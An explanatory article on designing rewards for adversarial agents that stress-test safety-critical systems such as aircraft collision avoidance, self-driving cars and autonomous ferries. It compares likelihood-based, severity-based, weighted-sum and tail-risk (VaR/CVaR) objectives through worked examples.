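# Risk-weighted rewards for adversarial testing agents

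## What an adversarial search agent does

An adversarial testing agent is a program that searches for the conditions under which another system fails. Engineers use these agents to test systems whose failures are rare and serious, such as aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving cars, ship autopilots and, more recently, language-model agents. The agent searches by trial and error, usually in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward, so whoever writes the reward decides which failures the agent looks for. A risk-weighted reward is higher for failures that are probable, have bad consequences, or both. It is meant to direct the search toward the failures that matter most to the people who must fix the system.

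*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple example, a simulated car approaching a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The car follows a standard traffic model, modified to keep a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road, so it stops at the crosswalk. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives starting values for a similar set-up. The car is 35 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 11.2 metres per second, while the pedestrian is 2 metres away and walking at 1 metre per second. If the car does not brake, it reaches the crosswalk in about three seconds.

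The car's driving program is the system under test. The search agent, or adversary, controls the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, which here is six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. In other tests a disturbance may be a gust of wind, another ship's change of course or a message to a language model. The state describes the situation at one moment, here the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and disturbances in one run, and the failure set contains the states that the tester counts as failures. Koren and colleagues included every collision, whoever was to blame.

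### The search loop

In each cycle, the adversary reads the state and picks a disturbance, such as a slight acceleration towards the far kerb together with a ten-centimetre error in the measured position. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the corrupted measurements to the car. The car's tracking software smooths them, the driving program brakes or holds its speed, and the simulator moves the car. The simulator then returns whether the new state lies in the failure set and how probable the disturbance was under a model of ordinary pedestrians and sensors. A reward function turns this into a single number, which the adversary uses to adjust its later choices. The run ends with a collision or at a time limit, and the simulator resets for the next run.

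Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for problems in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. It consists of the possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. Here the agent controls what goes wrong around the car. The car is part of the environment and its behaviour stays fixed, whereas in most uses of reinforcement learning for driving, the car is the learning agent.

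The Markov assumption can fail when the simulator hides part of its state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) faced this problem with a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which the US aviation regulator had supplied as compiled software whose internal memory the researchers could not read. Their adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than choosing disturbances directly. A given sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the sequence could stand in for the state. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance system and instead gave the adversary a neural network that retains information from earlier observations.

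Monte Carlo tree search, one of two learning methods that recur in this literature, keeps a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. On each pass it follows branches that have scored well or that it has seldom visited, adds a new disturbance at the end, and finishes the run with random choices. It then uses the return to update the estimated value of every step along that branch.

In policy-gradient learning, the policy is a neural network that maps the state to a probability distribution over disturbances. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that disturbances followed by above-average returns become more probable.

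Both methods found collisions at the crosswalk. In the most instructive scenario, the pedestrian hardly had to do anything unusual, because the driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road and then had too little time to stop. Koren and colleagues report that policy-gradient learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed, but this exaggerates the gap because they multiplied the average number of steps in a tree-search run by 100 to account for the repeat runs needed for confidence in the result. Per run, policy-gradient learning needed about one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many steps as tree search in the two harder scenarios, but in the easy one tree search reached a collision after roughly 18,500 steps, compared with 800,000 for policy-gradient learning. A clearer advantage of policy-gradient learning was that its collisions were closer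 to ordinary pedestrian and sensor behaviour in all three scenarios.

### Why random testing is not enough

Direct Monte Carlo sampling tests a system without an adversary. The tester draws disturbances at random from the model of ordinary use and counts the failures. This method needs no reward and gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. When failures are common, there is little reason to use another method.

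Random testing takes many runs to find rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 runs. The probability that 10,000 random runs all pass is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.905. From those passes, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 300,000 runs.

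In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much testing it took to find a rare failure in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of catching one fall, which is more than the humanoid's entire training had used. Their adversary chose only the starting pose, using a predictor trained on earlier versions of the humanoid that fell more often. It typically found a fall within a few dozen episodes, and the median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was about 61 times faster than random testing, taking a little over an hour instead of three days.

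The aircraft tests gave similar results. Lee and colleagues used tree search and random sampling, with equal computing time on a laptop, to look for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Tree search found more as the computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, written from a certification body's standpoint, says that random testing may use almost its whole budget on safe, uninformative cases.

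### Frequency in the search and frequency in use

An adversary finds failures efficiently because it abandons the conditions of ordinary use. It maximises expected return over the trajectories its own policy produces, whereas the failure rate is an average over the trajectories that occur in the world. Training deliberately makes these two distributions differ, so how often a failure appears in the adversary's output is not a direct measure of how often it will appear in use.

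The aircraft study illustrates the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. In nearly six million random encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later version of the software had one in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The first rate is about a thousand times the second, and the change of software version can explain little of that difference. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which 2,000 search iterations found at least one way to fail, however contrived. It may undercount the vulnerable positions, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 had no reachable failure or the search had missed one.

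In the ship tests, the number of collisions depended on the adversary. Sitorus and colleagues trained three learning algorithms against the same collision-avoidance system, each steering two hostile ships through 100 traffic cases. The algorithm with a memory caused a collision in 68 cases, and the others in 58 and 54. These counts measure the adversary's skill as much as the system's weakness, so they are useful mainly for comparing adversaries on one system, or systems under one adversary and one search budget.

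Recovering a failure rate from an adversary's samples requires a correction. The standard one is importance sampling, which weights each observed failure by its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the adversary. Suppose a pedestrian who stops halfway across appears in half of the adversary's runs and in one of every 10,000 real crossings. Each resulting collision then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002 of a collision. The correction requires a trustworthy model of ordinary use. It also requires the adversary to give some probability to every disturbance sequence that can cause a failure, because weighting cannot restore failures that the adversary never samples. A reward-maximising adversary tends to violate this second condition. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that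 searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one.

### Three aims and their rewards

The right reward depends on what the tester wants to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding the worst failure belongs with finding the most likely one, since both involve ranking failures and searching for the top one.

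A tester who wants to find any failure at all can reward the adversary just for reaching the failure set. In practice, testers usually add a reward for coming close, because a reward that is zero in almost every run gives the adversary nothing to learn from. The search can stop at its first success, and that one counterexample proves that the system can violate its specification, though it may show little else. Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains failure is almost always reachable: an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving program can prevent the crash. These rewards do not steer the adversary toward more informative crashes.

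To estimate the failure rate, the tester scores each run one for a failure and zero otherwise, and needs the average score under ordinary use. An adversary can help by choosing where to sample, but its reward must favour covering all the failures, each in proportion to its likelihood, rather than maximising the score. Corso and colleagues give the ideal sampling distribution as the distribution of ordinary use, restricted to the runs that fail and divided by the total probability of failure. That probability is what the tester is trying to find, so the distribution can't be computed in advance and practical methods approximate it. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, importance-sampling methods suit this task, while reinforcement learning is better suited to finding any failure or the most likely one.

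*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for always estimating the failure rate, because a tester who has mapped the distribution of failures has necessarily found some and can identify the most likely one. The reasoning is sound, but mapping the distribution takes many episodes. On the humanoid, the guided method of Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence. That was 1/34 as many as random sampling needed, but still hundreds of times as many as it took to find one fall. An engineer debugging an early prototype may reasonably settle for finding one fall.

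To find the most likely or the worst failure, a tester needs a reward that distinguishes among failures. Adaptive stress testing, the family of methods behind the crosswalk and aircraft studies, does this for likelihood by penalising improbable disturbances. If the search succeeds, it returns the most probable single failure trajectory. This does not bound the total failure rate, because many slightly less probable trajectories can add up to a high one. Finding the worst failure requires a reward that increases with the severity of the consequences. The most likely failure may not be the worst. At the crosswalk, the most likely collision may be a slow bump and the worst a full-speed impact that requires an improbable sensor error. An adversary maximises a single number, so a tester who cares about both likelihood and severity must decide how much probability to trade for greater severity.

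## Likelihood: rewarding the most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) ranks failures by likelihood alone. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method while ACAS X was still under development. Nobody expected ACAS X to prevent every near mid-air collision, because pilots need time to respond, sensors are noisy, and pilots will not tolerate constant alerts. The researchers therefore looked for the most probable of those that remained.

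### The objective and the reward

Write xₜ for the disturbance at step t, sₜ for the state, and p(xₜ | sₜ) for the probability of that disturbance in that state under the model of ordinary use. For a run of n steps, the adversary's problem is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ lying in the failure set.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and this problem has a product and a constraint. The reward has to translate both. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this version:

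| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached the failure set | 0 |
| The run has ended safely | −α − β × miss distance |
| Any other step | log p |

The constant α is a large penalty for ending safely, and β weights the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. Lee and colleagues first gave every safe run a reward of minus infinity, which expresses the constraint exactly. But all safe runs then scored the same, so the search amounted to random sampling until it happened on a collision. They replaced the infinity with a finite penalty that grows with the miss distance.

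The logarithm turns the product into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. Suppose one failure takes two disturbances with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another takes two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05. The products are 0.100 and 0.045, and the sums of natural logarithms are −2.30 and −3.10. Both measures put the first failure ahead. They always agree, because the logarithm is an increasing function. (Lee and colleagues, in the journal version of 2020, appeal to its convexity, but the argument needs only that it increases.)

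Logarithms also keep very small probabilities usable. Corso and colleagues list an alternative in which the search's cost function includes the trajectory's raw probability multiplied by a constant. Some of the aircraft collisions had likelihoods near 10⁻¹⁷, so the constant would have to be enormous for the probability to affect a cost that also includes a miss distance in feet.

Every step must carry the same weight. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues apply no discount. With a discount of 5% per step, a disturbance 30 steps into the run would be penalised only about a fifth as much as it should be, and the search would favour trajectories that leave their least likely disturbances until the end.

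The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain event and falls as the event becomes less probable, so adding log p to the reward penalises improbable disturbances. Koren and colleagues, in their 2020 formulation, instead subtract a term that they recommend making proportional to log p. Taken literally, that rewards the least probable disturbances, so the sign is worth checking before copying the formula. Their crosswalk example avoids the problem by subtracting the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its mean. This penalty is close to one based on log p but not identical. It penalises one disturbance of two standard deviations as much as two disturbances of one standard deviation each, whereas under a normal distribution log p would penalise the single large one twice as much as the two smaller ones together.

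### How large the penalty must be

The penalty has to be large enough that the adversary never does better by ending safely. If runs last 50 steps and the least probable disturbance allowed has log p = −20, or about two chances in a billion, the worst-scoring failing run uses that disturbance at every step and, with no penalty, scores 50 × (−20) = −1,000. The best-scoring safe run uses only disturbances that were certain to happen, so its log-probabilities sum to zero and its score is minus the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 1,000 for every failing run to outscore every safe one. With a penalty of 500, a safe run whose log-probabilities sum to −20 would score −520 and outscore a failing run whose log-probabilities sum to −600.

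This is a worst case. One of the aircraft collisions had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or a log-probability of about −40 for the whole run. A tester might even choose a small penalty on purpose. With a penalty of 40, the search would discard any failure more than about 10¹⁷ times less probable than an uneventful run, and few engineers would object to losing it.

The guarantee also requires a lower bound on log p, which a normal distribution lacks unless the tester truncates it. Without that bound, for any penalty, however large, some disturbance is improbable enough to outweigh it. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel drew the speeds and headings of other vessels from truncated normal distributions. They penalized a safe run only by its miss distance and gave failure a bonus high enough to outweigh "the maximum cumulative unlikeliness". A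 large bonus for failure has the same effect as a large fixed penalty for a safe run, because only the difference between the two final rewards matters.

### The aircraft experiments

ACAS X instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters lasting up to 50 one-second steps, in which every aircraft carried the system. For the two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model built from US radar data supplied the starting positions and the probabilities of pilots' ordinary manoeuvres. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The sensors had no noise, so the adversary controlled only the flying that no instruction governed.

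The researchers sorted the 18 two-aircraft collisions by hand and found that few had a single cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a sharp turn cut the time available, or a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it. In another group, the aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other.

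With three aircraft, all starting on a circle and heading for its centre, the search found collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most interesting was a deadlock in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three flew at the same prescribed climb rate as they converged, so they gained no vertical separation. This collision had a likelihood of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. Another, in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others, had a likelihood of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Lee and colleagues doubted that any system could have resolved it. The deadlock was billions of times more probable, and engineers could repair it. This contrast is the best evidence in these experiments for ranking by likelihood, although it comes from only two examples and the developers already knew about the deadlock.

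Lee and colleagues concluded in 2015 that tree search was better than random sampling both at finding collisions and at maximising their likelihood. Their comparison establishes the first conclusion but not the second, because random sampling found no collisions whose likelihoods could be compared. Tree search also earned a higher total reward, but that reward mixes likelihood with miss distance. A fairer test would run the same tree search without the log p term and check whether its collisions were less probable.

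The journal version adds a comparison between ACAS X and TCAS, the system it was to replace. The adversary drove two simulators, one for each system, with the same random seeds and earned reward when one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 trajectories in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Because the search kept up to ten trajectories per starting position, it is better to count the starting positions that led to these failures, which numbered 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X also did better in random simulations of much larger sets of encounters, reducing the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and according to Vatle and colleagues, the stress tests contributed to the case for certifying it.

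### Recent tests on ships

The reward has changed little since. Vatle and colleagues used it on an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a passenger ferry that carried about 1,500 people across a canal in Trondheim in 2022. The ferry avoids collisions only by changing speed, and every four seconds it updates its estimates of other vessels' positions. The adversary steered those vessels and added noise to the estimates. At first, most of the failures were vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still, so the researchers redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving. After that change, the search found 4,493 failures in 50,000 episodes when it chose disturbances directly and 4,035 when it chose random seeds.

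Many of these were still odd. In one, a vessel heading west turned south towards the ferry about seven seconds before impact. The model made each vessel's initial heading the most probable one, so the reward penalised that turn. But the bonus for failure was larger than any possible sum of such penalties, as it must be for the search to find failures. Even the most likely failure the search can find may therefore be very unlikely, and Vatle and colleagues concede that the realism of their collisions is debatable.

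Sitorus and colleagues restate the log-probability reward in their 2026 ship tests, but they don't rely on it to keep traffic believable. Their own reward draws hostile ships towards an interception and discourages abrupt changes of course. A ship can choose a new waypoint only when it has reached the last one, and each waypoint must bring it closer to its destination. Earlier adversaries adjusted a ship's acceleration at short fixed intervals, which tended to produce jerky, unrealistic tracks. Sitorus and colleagues' method doesn't require a probability model of how captains steer, but it also doesn't estimate how likely the resulting collisions are.

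### Is the most likely failure the most useful one?

Koren and colleagues look for the most likely failure because it sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure and shows engineers a weakness they can address. Lee and colleagues add that repairs have drawbacks. Tuning ACAS X to intervene before a sudden manoeuvre would also make it alert more often in ordinary traffic, so a designer needs to know how probable the manoeuvre is to judge whether the repair is worthwhile.

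The upper limit does not apply to the total probability of failure, which can be far higher. Suppose system A's most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, but ten million other trajectories also fail, each with half that probability. System A then fails about once in 200 runs. System B has only one failing trajectory, with a probability of one in a million. Comparing their most likely failures makes B look a thousand times worse, even though A fails 5,000 times as often.

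In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer sample from the whole distribution of failures instead of searching for the best one. They start many chains from different disturbances so that no one kind of failure dominates. Their method must calculate how small changes in each disturbance alter the outcome, which would rule it out for compiled software like the ACAS X prototype. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) has the same goal but trains a generative model to produce failing trajectories, which doesn't require access to the system's internals. On five test problems, this method covered the range of failures better than the methods it was compared with.

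Whether a failure counts as likely depends on the environment model. The aircraft simulator left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives pilots, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this made sudden manoeuvres look more probable than they are. The score also leaves out the probability of the starting position. In one encounter, ACAS X failed to prevent a collision that TCAS avoided, but the aircraft began in a configuration that they may never have been able to reach.

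Multiplying the step probabilities together also distorts the likelihood when disturbances persist. If a sensor is stuck two standard deviations from the truth for ten steps, a model with independent errors counts ten separate errors. Under a normal distribution, each lowers the log-probability by 2 relative to no error, for a total of 20. If a single miscalibration caused them all, the total should be closer to 2, and the search would underestimate the probability of a plausible fault by a factor of about 65 million.

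The score also depends on the length of the run. Julian and colleagues tested a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images, with an adversary that altered the pixels. A failure that took 11 large disturbances scored −98 and outranked one that took 24 smaller disturbances and scored −123, although each of the smaller ones was much more probable. That order may be right, but the order can depend on an arbitrary choice of measurement unit. For a quantity that varies continuously, p is a probability density, which can exceed one. If a position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the peak value of log p is about +1.4 when the tester works in metres and −3.2 in centimetres. Each uneventful step therefore raises the score in metres and lowers it in centimetres, which can reverse the order of a short failure and a long one. Positive values of log p also violate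 an assumption of the penalty calculation. Subtracting the peak value from log p at every step removes both problems.

All of this assumes that the search finds the best trajectory. Koren and colleagues warn that it can stop at a local optimum, a trajectory that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. This seems to have happened in the experiments of Julian and colleagues. Tree search found a failure scoring −148 when it could choose between two disturbances at each step, the largest allowed in either direction. When it could choose from six, including those two, it found one scoring −250. The first trajectory was still available, so the second search should have scored at least −148, but the failure it found was about 10⁴⁴ times less probable. When a search falls short in this way, the likelihood of the best failure it found is no longer an upper limit. It shows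 only that the most likely failure is at least that probable.

### What a likelihood reward leaves out

Even a perfect search with a perfect model would not account for how severe a failure is. Lee and colleagues write, "We do not distinguish between varying degrees of a failure". In the aircraft tests, two aircraft that passed 490 feet apart at nearly the same altitude counted the same as two that collided.

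At the crosswalk, suppose the most likely scrape has a total log-probability of −30 and the most likely fatal crash has −35, which makes the crash about 150 times less probable. Both runs earn zero on reaching the failure set, so the scrape scores higher by 5, and it would still rank first if the margin were 0.01. A tester who considered a death 10,000 times as bad as a scrape would want the crash first, but the reward has no term for severity. The run also ends as soon as it enters the failure set, so if a scrape would have led to something worse a second later, the simulation stops before that happens.

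The tester could redefine failure to include only impacts above a certain speed. That would remove the scrapes, but the search would still rank the remaining failures by probability. An impact just over the threshold would rank above a slightly less probable one at twice the speed.

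## Severity and risk: adding consequences to the reward

Severity is how bad a failure's consequences are, regardless of how likely the failure is. Risk combines severity with likelihood. Safety engineers have long distinguished the two. The US military's system-safety standard, as presented in Rodriguez's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), defines severity as "the magnitude of potential consequences of a mishap", including death, injury, damage and monetary loss, and risk as a combination of that severity and the mishap's probability. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

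Neither definition gives a formula. The military standard uses a matrix that assigns one of four grades, from low to high, to each combination of severity category and probability level. A frequent but negligible mishap and an improbable but catastrophic one are both graded medium. An engineer can set priorities with these grades, but a search agent improves by comparing scores, so it would learn nothing from comparing two failures with the same grade. The tester therefore has to choose a formula, and different formulas lead the search to different failures.

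### An example with three failures

Suppose a driving system can fail in three ways. For simplicity, each failure has only one trajectory, so p is both the likelihood of that trajectory and the probability of the failure in one run of ordinary use. Cost measures severity, with a light scrape counting as 1.

| Failure | Probability p | Cost | log p | p × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1 | −4.61 | 0.010 |
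| B | 0.001 | 5 | −6.91 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.00001 | 200 | −11.51 | 0.002 |

The next table gives the failure that each rule ranks first.

| Rule | What the adversary maximises | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | p | A |
| Severity threshold of 5 | p, among failures that cost at least 5 | B |
| Product | p × cost | A |
| Severity alone | cost | C |
| Weighted sum | log p + λ × cost | A if λ is below about 0.035, otherwise C |

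The reward can also target the tail of the distribution, meaning the small fraction of runs with the most severe consequences. This rule applies to a whole set of runs, so it doesn't fit in a table of single failures.

### Thresholds, products and severity alone

The smallest change to adaptive stress testing is to add a threshold for failure, such as a minimum impact speed at the crosswalk. With a threshold of 5, A no longer counts as a failure, and B ranks above C because B is 100 times as probable.

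*CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, uses a threshold of this kind by setting a minimum closing speed for each type of collision, such as a rear-end impact. Closing speed is how fast two vehicles approach each other, measured here along the direction relevant to the collision type. A generated collision below the minimum incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall, which gives the generator a gradient to follow. Above the minimum the penalty is zero, so a much faster impact is no better than one that just qualifies.

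Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, raise the same objection to chance constraints, which limit the probability that a cost exceeds a threshold. They consider these constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes whose cost varies, because a cost already over the threshold can rise without affecting whether the constraint is met. A tester can largely avoid this problem by repeating the search with different thresholds. In the example, a threshold of 1 returns A, a threshold of 5 returns B, and any threshold above 5 and up to 200 returns C. This takes three searches instead of one, but a person can then decide among the three failures knowing their probabilities and costs.

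Multiplying probability by cost shows how much each failure adds to the average cost of a run. A adds 0.010, B 0.005 and C 0.002, so if all three repairs take the same effort, repairing A reduces the average cost most. The product is also easy to use in reinforcement learning. Because log(p × cost) = log p + log cost, the tester can keep the log p reward at each step and add log cost when the run fails. In a real system, the product equals a failure's expected cost only if p covers every trajectory that leads to that failure, but the search scores one trajectory at a time.

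The product is meaningful only if a cost twice as large represents an outcome twice as bad. C would rank above A if its cost were above 1,000 instead of 200, and reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of five about how much worse a death is than a scrape. Majumdar and Pavone start by requiring costs to be in money, so that they have a tangible value. Severity grades are a poor substitute. If a tester numbered four grades from 1 to 4 and used those numbers as costs, a catastrophe would count only four times as much as a negligible mishap, although the financial limits in the military standard rise tenfold from one grade to the next.

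Some formulas resemble a risk product but leave out severity. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) is inspired by the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, which combines the severity of injuries, how often a situation arises and how controllable it is. The paper defines a scenario's criticality as the probability of meeting it on the road multiplied by the probability that the automated vehicle then experiences the event of interest. If that event is a crash, criticality is the probability that the scenario occurs and ends in a crash, so a scrape and a fatal collision count equally unless the tester defines the event more narrowly.

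Rewarding severity alone removes p from the reward. The search selects C, and would do so even if C's probability were one in a trillion. This is useful for finding out how bad an outcome can get, for instance when deciding how strong a barrier must be. On an open road, the result is rarely informative because a full-speed crash is almost always reachable. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar point about designing a car for the worst case, saying that one whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". A tester can make the search somewhat more realistic by setting a minimum probability and maximising severity among the outcomes that meet it. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the search excludes C and selects B.

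### Why a weighted sum never selects B

The weighted sum log p + λ × cost looks like a natural compromise. The tester sets the weight λ, which determines how much improbability to accept for each extra unit of cost. In the example the scores are:

- A: −4.61 + λ
- B: −6.91 + 5λ
- C: −11.51 + 200λ

When λ is zero, A scores highest because it is the most likely. C's score rises fastest as λ grows, and it passes A's when λ reaches 6.91 / 199, or about 0.035. B's score does not pass A's until λ reaches 2.30 / 4, or about 0.58, and by then C scores more than 100 and B about −4. No value of λ ranks B first, even though B is 100 times as probable as C and five times as severe as A.

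If we plot each failure as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and log p on the vertical axis, choosing a weight sets the slope of a straight line. The highest-scoring failure is the last point the line touches as it moves up and to the right across the plot, so it must lie on the outer edge of the group, known as its convex hull. B has a cost of 5 and a probability of 0.001. At that cost, the line from A to C has a probability of 0.0087 (a log-probability of −4.74), so B lies below the line and, for any weight, A or C scores higher than B.

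B is still a reasonable choice, because neither of the other failures matches it on both probability and cost. Such options form the Pareto front. All three failures are on the front, but only A and C are on the part of the hull that a weighted sum can reach. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the same difficulty with three mining plans. Two plans each send the equipment to a site with only one mineral, and the third sends it to a site with smaller amounts of both. If the mixed site is poor enough, no weighting of the two minerals selects it, although a company that needed some of each might prefer it.

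*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows this happening to learning agents. One experiment used a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. Agents trained on weighted sums with 11 different sets of weights left large gaps in the Pareto front. An algorithm that kept many undominated options, instead of reducing each to one score, found all but one of the solutions.

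The experiment also included Chebyshev scoring, which ranks each option by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value available on any objective. In principle, this can select B. With weights of 1 per unit of cost and 50 per unit of log p, the largest shortfalls are 199 for A, 195 for B and 345 for C, so B ranks first because its shortfall is the smallest. In practice, the Chebyshev agents also lost solutions that they had found earlier in training, so a better formula does not guarantee that an agent will learn to choose the option that the formula ranks first.

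*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes, however, that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the agent may choose at random among its options. For example, an adversary could produce C in 2% of its runs and A in the rest. Its average cost is about 5, the same as B's, and its average log-probability is about −4.74, better than B's −6.91. The mixture therefore beats B on average, so B is no longer on the Pareto front. This result is reassuring when the agent's long-run average matters, but it does not help a tester who wants a list of failures to repair, because this adversary never produces B.

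The weight is also hard to set. Maximising log p + λ × cost is the same as maximising p × e^(λ × cost), so each extra unit of cost multiplies the score by the same factor. At a weight of 0.03, the 199 extra units of cost in C offset a 390-fold difference in probability, which is too little for C to outrank A, because A is 1,000 times as probable. At a weight of 0.1, they offset a difference of about 440-million-fold. If a tester changed the unit of cost from euros to cents, they would have to divide λ by 100 to keep the same ranking.

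Adding λ × log cost instead is easier to interpret, because it is equivalent to maximising p × cost^λ, with the ordinary product as the case λ = 1. Changing the unit of cost then does not change the ranking. But this is still a weighted sum, with log cost as a term, and it also never ranks B first, because B beats A only when λ is above 1.43 and beats C only when λ is below 1.25.

Rules that are not weighted sums complicate learning. Reinforcement learning methods usually assume that the return is a sum of separate rewards, so an agent can judge its next action without considering what it has already earned. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a nonlinear rule breaks this assumption. In its example, the agent had to reach a minimum on one objective and then save as much time as possible. Because the outcomes were partly random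 and the agent compared average values at each step, it settled on a policy whose average outcome was worse than that of the policy its designers wanted. A tester can avoid this problem by checking the threshold once, against the final cost of a run, as part of the definition of failure.

### The tail of the cost distribution

An insurer or regulator may be less interested in any single failure than in the expensive end of the whole distribution of costs. Finance has two standard measures of it. Value at risk at level α is the smallest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst α fraction of runs. In symbols,

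VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(cost > z) ≤ α

CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u for u from 0 to α

Suppose that no two of the failures A, B and C can occur in the same run, and that every other run has zero cost. Take α = 0.001, which corresponds to the worst thousandth of runs. The probability of a cost above 1 is 0.00101, just over α, and the probability of a cost above 5 is 0.00001, so the value at risk is 5. The worst thousandth contains every run with C, which is 0.00001 of all runs, and enough runs with B to make up the other 0.00099. The conditional value at risk is their average cost, (0.00001 × 200 + 0.00099 × 5) / 0.001 = 6.95. If C cost 200,000 instead of 200, the value at risk would still be 5, but the conditional value at risk would be about 2,005.

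The choice of α determines which failure contributes most to the conditional value at risk. Failure A accounts for 56% of it when α is 0.01, B for 71% when α is 0.001, and C for 82% when α is 0.0001. A tail measure can therefore give weight to B, the intermediate failure, which a weighted sum never selects.

Majumdar and Pavone use a more extreme example to argue against value at risk. One robot controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the value at risk is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second. Choosing the lower value at risk therefore means choosing the controller that has a cost of 10 billion one time in five. The conditional value at risk is about 2.7 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second. They recommend conditional value at risk and a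 family of measures built from it. They note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk for market risk in its 2014 guidelines.

Value at risk is, however, easier to estimate. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) makes it the target of a safety test because a tester can estimate it from samples without knowing the cost distribution, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the system's complexity. With 2,995 random runs, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that the largest observed cost is at least the value at risk at α = 0.001.

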